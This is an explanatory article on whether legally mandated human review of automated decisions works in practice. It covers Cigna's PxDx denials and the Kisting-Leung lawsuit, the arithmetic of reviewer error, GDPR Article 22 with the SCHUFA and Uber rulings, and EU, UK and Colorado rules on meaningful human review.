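# Mandated human review of automated decisions: real oversight or rubber stamp?

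## What a mandated reviewer does and when a review helps

Many organisations let software make the first decision about a person, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, refuse a loan, remove a post or call a patient back after a scan. Laws, contracts and payment rules often require a human to review the software's output or sign it off. That human is a *mandated reviewer*, and the organisation that uses the software is the *deployer*. What mandated reviewers do varies greatly. Lawyers call it *meaningful human review* when the reviewer has the time, knowledge, evidence and authority to change the outcome. A *rubber stamp* is a review that approves the software's output without examining the case.

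### Cigna's PxDx system

That difference is central to a long-running dispute over American health insurance. In many US states a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this duty. Cigna keeps a list that pairs tests and procedures with the diagnoses for which it will pay. Software compares claims with the list and sends the mismatches to company doctors, called medical directors, who sign the denials in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

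The system, known as PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), made it cheaper to deny claims. Under the usual procedure, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. A denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, its officials estimated that the company would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save roughly $2.4 million. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside doctor reversed it seven months after the blood test, which had found a deficiency. ProPublica did not report how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and one reversal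 is not enough to estimate the number.

Cigna rejects this account. It told ProPublica that describing its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", and that the system exists to speed up payment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that patients lose no care, because the review follows treatment, and that PxDx does not run on AI or an algorithm. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little, because the question about the doctor who signs is the same whether a simple lookup table or a neural network picks out claims for refusal.

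Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and a California statute allows only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional to refuse care on that ground. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx was enough. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the statute, he added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

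The word "allegedly" matters because a judge at that stage must assume that the plaintiffs' account is true. Drozd also gave Cigna much of what it wanted. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, and he removed three of the six plaintiffs from the rest of the case because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx was never used on their claims. The remaining plaintiffs could therefore win their claim over the missing review without showing that Cigna owed them any money.

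The facts are still in dispute. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. When it was filed, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

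### Who reviews, under what duty, and when

Three other jobs resemble that of Cigna's medical directors. When a social media platform's classifier removes a post and the user appeals, a *moderator* checks the post against the platform's rules and restores it or confirms the removal. When a lender's scoring model rejects an application, a *credit analyst* reconsiders it, perhaps with pay slips or an explanation that the model never had. In a hospital or screening programme, a *radiologist* reads a scan that AI has also read and decides whether the patient needs further tests. Many European breast screening programmes already had two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called *double reading*, so the AI there joins or replaces a human colleague.

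The duty to review can be legal or commercial. California's statute imposes a legal duty, which the insurers it covers cannot escape by rewriting their policies. The promise in Cigna's plans is commercial, and Cigna could in principle have worded it differently. Under payment rules, a doctor or hospital that skips the required reading does not get the fee. The categories overlap in practice, as when the Cigna plaintiffs sue over a contractual promise. They can do so because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, requires those who run a plan to follow its terms.

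The timing of a review probably matters more than the source of the duty to review. Radiologists and medical directors review cases before the decision takes effect, and they see every case in their queue. Moderators who hear appeals and analysts who reconsider refusals review on request, so they see only contested cases. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that review on request relies on people the decision has already harmed to ask for it, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so. Review on request also catches mainly wrongful refusals, because hardly anyone appeals a loan that the machine should not have granted.

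### The arithmetic of review

Whether a review makes decisions more accurate depends on three rates. The machine's error rate, *p*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. An *override* is any decision to change or reject the machine's output, and the *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. The errors that remain after the review are those the reviewer missed and those the reviewer introduced.

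Error rate after review = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is lower than *p* only if *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which means the reviewer must correct more errors than they create.

If a machine decides 10,000 cases with a 2% error rate, it gets 200 wrong and 9,800 right. A reviewer with a detection rate of 50% corrects 100 of the errors and misses the other 100. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions, that adds 196 errors, for a total of 296, and the error rate rises from 2% to 2.96%. With a false override rate of 0.5%, the reviewer adds only 49 errors, and the error rate falls to 1.49%. Review leaves the error rate unchanged when the false override rate is about 1.02%.

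Rearranging the condition gives *d*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct, which are 49 to 1 when it errs in 2% of cases. So the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. As the machine improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil, so the required ratio rises steeply.

| Machine error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to change a wrong output than a right one | Highest tolerable false override rate if *d* = 50% | The same if *d* = 90% |
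|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% | 10% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.02% | 1.84% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

The reviewer in the last row wrongly changes fewer than one correct decision in a thousand, which is a lot to ask of anyone doing repetitive work. If engineers have already removed the obvious errors, the remaining ones are likely to be harder for a person to see, so *d* could fall just as the required accuracy rises. Green makes the related point that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask those same people to check the predictions.

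A reviewer who rubber-stamps every output has *d* = 0 and *f* = 0, so the error rate stays at *p*. This wastes money and may reassure people falsely, but it does less damage than a diligent reviewer with poor judgement does. The *override rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the output, is therefore a bad measure of quality on its own. In the example above, the harmful reviewer overrides 296 outputs and the helpful one only 149. Green notes that some official guidance treats a reviewer who agrees with the machine too often as no reviewer. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a deployer could satisfy the guidance by having its staff change more correct outputs.

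Errors are rarely equally bad, though the condition above assumes they are. A missed cancer, for example, is worse than a needless second scan. If correcting one of the machine's errors does *k* times as much good as overturning a correct decision does harm, the condition becomes *kpd* > (1 − *p*)*f*, and the reviewer with the 2% false override rate does more good than harm once *k* exceeds 1.96.

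When review happens only on request, the error rate among reviewed decisions is probably higher than among decisions in general, because people who appeal often have a reason to. Suppose 20% of appealed decisions are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors can then wrongly overturn up to 12.5% of the correct decisions before doing net harm, which is a far easier standard to meet. But decisions that nobody appeals go unreviewed. If wrongly refused patients appealed at the 5% rate that Cigna expected overall, even a perfect reviewer would leave 95% of the wrong denials in place.

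### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green complains that lawmakers have mostly not tried to find out the values of *d* and *f*, which a formula cannot supply. He collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about contested American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, with the European Union's data protection law as the main model. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the machine's advice. The other seven specify that human input should be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but between them they call for reviewers to be able to disagree, to understand how the system works, and to weigh all the relevant information.

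Green's first criticism is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. A ban on "solely" automated decisions encourages token sign-off. Giving people discretion does not help much if they use it badly, and in the studies he reviews they tend to accept wrong outputs (*automation bias*) and also reject right ones. American judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the terms used above, *d* is too low and *f* too high. However, he also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He is sceptical that better training and design could help much, but calls it an open question. His evidence seems to give a strong reason to distrust an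 untested review, but a weaker reason to conclude that a particular group of radiologists or credit analysts must fail.

His second criticism is that having a reviewer makes a bad system look safe to adopt and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the reviewer. This criticism does not depend on the first being right in every case. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, almost any review passes the arithmetic test, since even a reviewer who overrode matches at random would reduce errors. The test only compares the machine with and without a reviewer, so it does not show whether anyone should use the machine.

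Green would therefore replace human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls *institutional oversight*, in two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would rely mostly on the algorithm where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has been shown to be trustworthy, and leave the decision to people where the opposite holds. In cases between these, the agency would have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials concerned, that people decide better with the algorithm than they did before. It would also have to keep monitoring after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on new surveillance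 technology.

The main strength of the first stage is that it puts the burden of proof on the deployer, who is best placed to measure *d* and *f*. It would also work outside government, since an insurer or a bank could run the same experiments. The second stage is harder to apply to private deployers. No council votes on Cigna's software, so a regulator would have to take the council's place.

### Purposes other than accuracy

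Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they protect people from a machine's errors, biases and inflexibility, but legislators may want a human involved for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person may fill. The person may correct the system, which includes adapting a generally sound output to an unusual situation; take over or shut the system down in an emergency; give reasons for decisions; protect the dignity of those affected; or carry legal liability or blame. The person may also serve as proof that somebody has done something, slow the process down, preserve a job (the "warm body" role), or connect the system with its users. One reviewer can fill several of these roles at once. Some of them have nothing to do with accuracy, and a legislator might knowingly accept more errors for the sake of dignity.

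Crootof and colleagues are hardly more optimistic than Green about how reviewers perform. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the machine, add a human with the matching strength, and assume that the strengths will add up. The result can just as easily combine human slowness with machine rigidity. But the paper's list of reviewers' roles does change what counts as failure, because nobody can tell whether adding a reviewer has worked without knowing what the reviewer is for.

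Some of the nine purposes still require the reviewer to examine the case. A doctor who has not opened the file cannot give a patient reasons for the decision, and it is hard to see how her signature respects his dignity. A rubber stamp can serve other purposes, such as keeping someone employed or having someone to blame. The accountability role deserves particular suspicion because, to the reviewer, it can look just like the scapegoating that Green describes.

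The history of PxDx best fits the idea that human review serves to slow decisions down. Before PxDx, a denial needed a nurse and a doctor, so Cigna paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. That helped patients, including some whose tests were unnecessary by Cigna's account, even if no medical director ever caught a wrongful denial. PxDx still required a doctor's signature but removed most of the cost of review.

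## What European law counts as human review

Cigna's medical directors signed every PxDx denial. The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018. Under Article 22, whether a human made the decision depends on what the person did before signing, so a signature alone would not prove that one had. Newer EU laws on consumer credit, online platforms and AI add duties, each worded differently.

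### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, split the rule into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious enough. The court also called the rule a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

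An organisation may automate the whole decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same three rights. Stricter limits apply to health data and other sensitive information.

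A human can therefore enter the process before or after the decision. If someone genuinely takes part beforehand, Article 22 does not apply, so the organisation needs no exception and owes no later review under that article. If nobody does, the organisation needs an exception and must generally provide a reviewer to anyone who asks. Companies thus have a good reason to involve a person before the decision, and it costs them least if that person only clicks to approve it.

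In joint guidelines, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which any click would take a decision outside the rule. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, they require human involvement to be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The person should also consider all the relevant data, a point that Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, repeats from the guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The guidelines thus cover the authority, knowledge and evidence that meaningful human review needs, but not the time.

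Some national courts demand more of public bodies. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes an Italian dispute over software that sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. An administrative court in Lazio held in 2019 that automation may play only an auxiliary role in such decisions and can never replace an official's own inquiry. On that view, merely checking the software's answer is not enough, because it leaves the main role to the software.

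### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the CJEU calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

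If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU avoided this gap by treating the score as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the third condition, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

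This greatly weakens the defence that a bank clerk made the final call. Even if the clerk signs the refusal and it counts as a human decision, that no longer exempts the underlying score from Article 22. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the scoring agency, not just the lender, now has to comply with Article 22. The agency needs one of the three exceptions and has to offer human intervention. That fits awkwardly with how credit works, since a SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry but cannot grant the loan.

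The defence still holds if lenders give the score limited weight. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, stresses that the result rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU set no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. "In almost all cases" means a very low override rate for low scores, which does not by itself prove that the clerks are careless. But the CJEU was deciding who owes the applicant an explanation and a way to object, and for that purpose it makes sense to ask which step usually settles the outcome.

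SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own, and that they could keep using it as before. This is the clerk defence again, applied to a lender's general practice instead of a single refusal. This claim could be checked against lenders' own records.

As National Law Review notes, the CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception for scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new provision on scoring, but parliament had not passed it when the coalition collapsed that November.

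### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers from London had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber said it did the human review itself, whereas SCHUFA said the review happened elsewhere. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision under internal protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output.

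Uber's review process looks respectable on paper. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court in 2021 accepted Uber's description of it, including the rule that two employees had to agree, as "meaningful human intervention".

Uber told the appeal court that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But according to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, Uber gave the court no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after the first warning and then decided whether to close the account. Nor did Uber explain how its employees had influenced the outcome. For three of the drivers, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation published by Fountain Court, the chambers of a London barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had therefore broken Article 22. The remaining driver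 lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

The two courts heard about much the same process and differed mainly in how much proof they expected. Since the appeal, a written protocol and a second reviewer count for little unless the deployer can show what the reviewers did. This burden of proof is close to the one Green wants to place on government agencies, but it arises only when someone sues.

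The interview is weaker evidence of real human review than the court seems to have assumed. An employee can listen to a driver and then confirm the software's decision regardless, and a radiologist can examine a scan thoroughly without meeting the patient. An interview does matter in a fraud case, because the driver may be able to explain a suspicious detour that the software can only detect.

The cases were also about the right to an explanation. In 2021 the district court had ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first Dutch recognition of such a right. The appeal court went further. According to Biber, it treated these processes at the two companies as automated decisions: assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating the probability of fraud and closing accounts on suspicion of fraud.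 The companies had to disclose which factors they used and the general weights of those factors, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. They could not withhold everything by citing trade secrets.

But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. A company with a genuine reviewer therefore owes no such explanation, even if the software did most of the work. Metikoš objects that the GDPR's wording allows a broader reading, and that Austria's data protection authority adopted one in 2020. His objection matters in practice because a driver who does not know why the software flagged him can give a human reviewer little useful information.

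The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. According to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

A far larger sanction followed in August 2026, for different decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that it never automated permanent removals, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126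 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber plans to appeal. The fine shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer, but it helps little with the harder question of when a human reviewer's role is only symbolic.

### Credit, platforms and high-risk AI

Newer laws require human involvement in situations that Article 22 does not cover or covers only vaguely. The table includes the United Kingdom, which has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU.

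| Law | When the duty arises | What the text requires of the person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | A borrower asks, after a credit assessment that involved automated processing of personal data | No stated qualification | 20 November 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | A platform decides a user's complaint about moderation | "Appropriately qualified" | 17 February 2024; 2023 for the largest platforms |
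| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A deployer uses a high-risk system | Competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person asks, after a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No stated qualification | February 2026 |

The Consumer Credit Directive deals most directly with the clerk defence, because its duty applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if it isn't "solely" automated. A borrower can therefore demand human intervention even if a clerk signed the refusal. The lender must then explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It must also hear the borrower's point of view and, on request, review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects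 an application must tell the applicant about the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result. EU legislators adopted the directive in October 2023, two months before the SCHUFA judgment.

Article 18 of the directive gives borrowers a right to a second look, but it does not explicitly require the reviewer to be someone other than the clerk who signed the refusal, or to look at anything beyond the score. The national laws that implement the directive may be more specific.

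The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires human involvement at the appeal stage. A platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically, but if the user complains, it must decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" could mean that a moderator reads each post, or that a manager oversees a system that proposes hundreds of answers an hour. The ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means seems to rule out the most extreme version of the second arrangement, but it relies on the same word, "solely", that caused difficulty in Article 22. A court that followed the Amsterdam reasoning would ask the platform what its staff contributed to the decision.

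The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

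These rules generally don't require anyone to review each decision. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes Article 14 as requiring that a human be *able* to override the system. A bank might comply by having staff monitor the scoring model and step in when something looks wrong, even if thousands of refusals go out unread. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. So the AI Act does not replace Article 22 or the Consumer Credit Directive for a borrower who wants someone to look at her own case.

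Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also points out that a regulator can check whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but has trouble telling whether that person could really overturn an output. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at least address the principle. As Bauer summarizes them, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

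McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the person in the loop is or how companies should organise the job. Article 26 does list the qualities the person needs, but she is right that it leaves the practical arrangements to the deployer. Biber, writing about an earlier draft, welcomes its warning about automation bias but argues that it neglects people's trivial mistakes, such as a misspelt name on a benefits form. A human official would forgive the error, but a reviewer who checks only whether the system applied its rules correctly would let the resulting refusal stand.

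The deadlines for the AI Act's duties have also moved. As Bauer sets out, the duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, move to 2 August 2028. The AI Act's oversight rules therefore do not yet bind the lender or the hospital. Ordinary content moderation is not on the high-risk list, so moderators work under the Digital Services Act instead.

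Article 86 of the AI Act fills one gap that Metikoš identified. For most Annex III systems, it gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision on the system's output, even if a human played a real part in the decision.

### Changes to Article 22 and the British test

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of a separate package on data law. The new text would list the conditions under which an organisation may automate a decision, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to one. It would also state that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would help lenders, because applicants can currently argue that a bank does not need to automate a refusal that a clerk could handle, and the new text would largely remove that argument. Applicants would keep the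 right to human intervention after the decision.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU law leaves the word "meaningful" to guidelines. Anyone applying the British test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, so a clerk's review is less likely to count if the clerk relies almost entirely on a credit score. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not qualify.

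The same Act makes full automation easier. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, a British organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22. It has to inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. A lender can therefore refuse applicants automatically and have a person review a refusal only if the applicant asks. The British definition of a human decision is clearer than the EU's, but more of the protection now depends on people asking for review.

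### Time per case

None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. Their rules on timing are mostly deadlines for the organisation. A platform must handle complaints in a "timely" manner, and a lender must announce a refusal "without delay". These deadlines protect people from long waits, but they push companies with too few reviewers to review cases faster. The laws also don't limit how many cases one reviewer may handle in a day, or specify how often a competent reviewer would be expected to disagree with the machine.

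A European court is very unlikely to consider a review meaningful if it was as short as those Cigna's doctors allegedly carried out. But the guidelines do not specify whether two minutes is enough for a lender to review a short credit file, or whether 20 seconds is enough for a platform's moderator to review a post in a dialect they only half understand.

Legislators may have had good reasons not to set a minimum review time. Some cases take only seconds, and a reviewer can leave a file open until the minimum has passed without reading it. The Amsterdam court's method, which looks for evidence of what the reviewers did, adapts better to different kinds of work. But it depends on a person who is willing to sue and can wait. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018, and the CJEU did not answer the Wiesbaden court's question until December 2023.

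## What United States law requires of lenders, radiologists and platforms

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether a person must review a machine's decision depends on the industry, and often on the state. Federal law requires lenders to tell refused borrowers why they were refused, but it doesn't entitle borrowers to have a person review the decision. Several rules together keep physicians reading every mammogram. Social media platforms are allowed to moderate posts entirely by machine, although one court ruling gives them a reason to have staff open suspected child-abuse files.

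### Colorado's right to a human review

Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days, and either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit files and requires the credit bureau to investigate. Neither act requires the lender to have a person reconsider the refusal.

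Colorado has gone further with Senate Bill 26-189. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to its official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The act replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services.

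The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies these duties only when software "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the applicant. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and describe the software's role. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

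Colorado's act defines "meaningful" precisely, unlike the policies in Green's collection that called for "meaningful" human input. The reviewer must have training for the task and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also understand the software's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. Like the European guidelines, the definition does not address the time available for review.

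### The presumption that a score mattered

An applicant cannot easily prove that a score influenced a refusal, because the evidence is in the lender's files and the loan officer's head. The rules Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore put the burden of proof on the deployer. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

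A deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who made the decision independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". The deployer can also point to a decision that went against the output.

The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list. A credit analyst who reads an applicant's pay slips and bank statements seems comparable to the first manager, while one who only checks the score against a cut-off seems comparable to the second.

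Colorado's rule is stricter on the clerk defence than the SCHUFA judgment, which rested on a finding about how banks generally behave. In Colorado, the lender must prove what happened in the particular case. The reference to time also goes beyond the European texts. "Reasonably necessary" sets no minimum time, but a deployer would struggle to show that 1.2 seconds was enough to analyse anything besides the software's output.

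The weight the rules give to disagreement with the software is more questionable. An earlier proposal, which the law firm Fisher Phillips described in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, applied the presumption only if the output was consistent with the final decision. The adopted rules instead count inconsistency as evidence in the deployer's favor. A decision against the score suggests that the score did not settle the matter, but it doesn't show that the decision was right. If the software approves an applicant and an analyst then refuses her, the act may not even protect her, since the software did not cause the refusal.

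If a lender rebuts the presumption, the decision falls outside the act and the applicant loses the right to a later review. Article 22 works in much the same way, except that a Colorado lender needs records of the earlier review to avoid the later one.

### The reviewer's independence, training and deadlines

When the act applies and a refused applicant asks for a review, different requirements govern the reviewer. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describes them most fully. The department revised its proposals before adopting them, so the draft shows its approach but does not always match the binding wording.

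The draft requires the reviewer, whenever feasible, to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive does not explicitly require this. The reviewer must have enough knowledge of the subject for the seriousness of the harm, and must be trained in objectivity, the subject and the information the software considers. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer's decision, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. That protection addresses a weakness in most definitions of authority, under which an employee can have the formal power to overturn a refusal and still expect to be punished for using it.

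The August draft bars the use of "ADMT", the act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology, to assist in the review. Staney also finds a ban on software assistance in the adopted text. The purpose is presumably to stop a deployer from answering a complaint about one model with the output of another. But the act's definition of ADMT excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review, so under the draft a reviewer could probably read a language model's summary of the applicant's file. If the summary left out an important bank statement, the reviewer might never notice.

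The deployer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and the adopted rules keep both deadlines. Under the August draft, it must also suspend the adverse decision until the review is finished, where possible. Its reply must state the result, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to the evidence, so it cannot just repeat the software's general logic.

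The draft's record-keeping requirements could be its most useful part. The deployer would have to keep timestamps and record who the reviewer was, what training and authority they had, what evidence was available, what they decided and why. Uber lost its Amsterdam case against three drivers partly because it could not give the court this kind of information. With such records, an investigator could calculate how long reviews took and how often they changed the outcome, but not the detection rate, because nobody would know which of the confirmed refusals were wrong.

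### "Commercially reasonable" review and the store card

Companies can decline some refused applicants' requests for review under Colorado's AI act, and the adopted rules set out when, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also extend the act to loan servicing and debt collection, so it covers decisions about existing borrowers as well as new applicants.

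Under the August draft, seven factors determine whether a review is commercially reasonable. They include the size of the harm and whether it can be reversed, the value of looking at more evidence, the cost of the review, the deployer's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. The deployer must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The deployer can overcome that presumption by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible or that it could not change the outcome.

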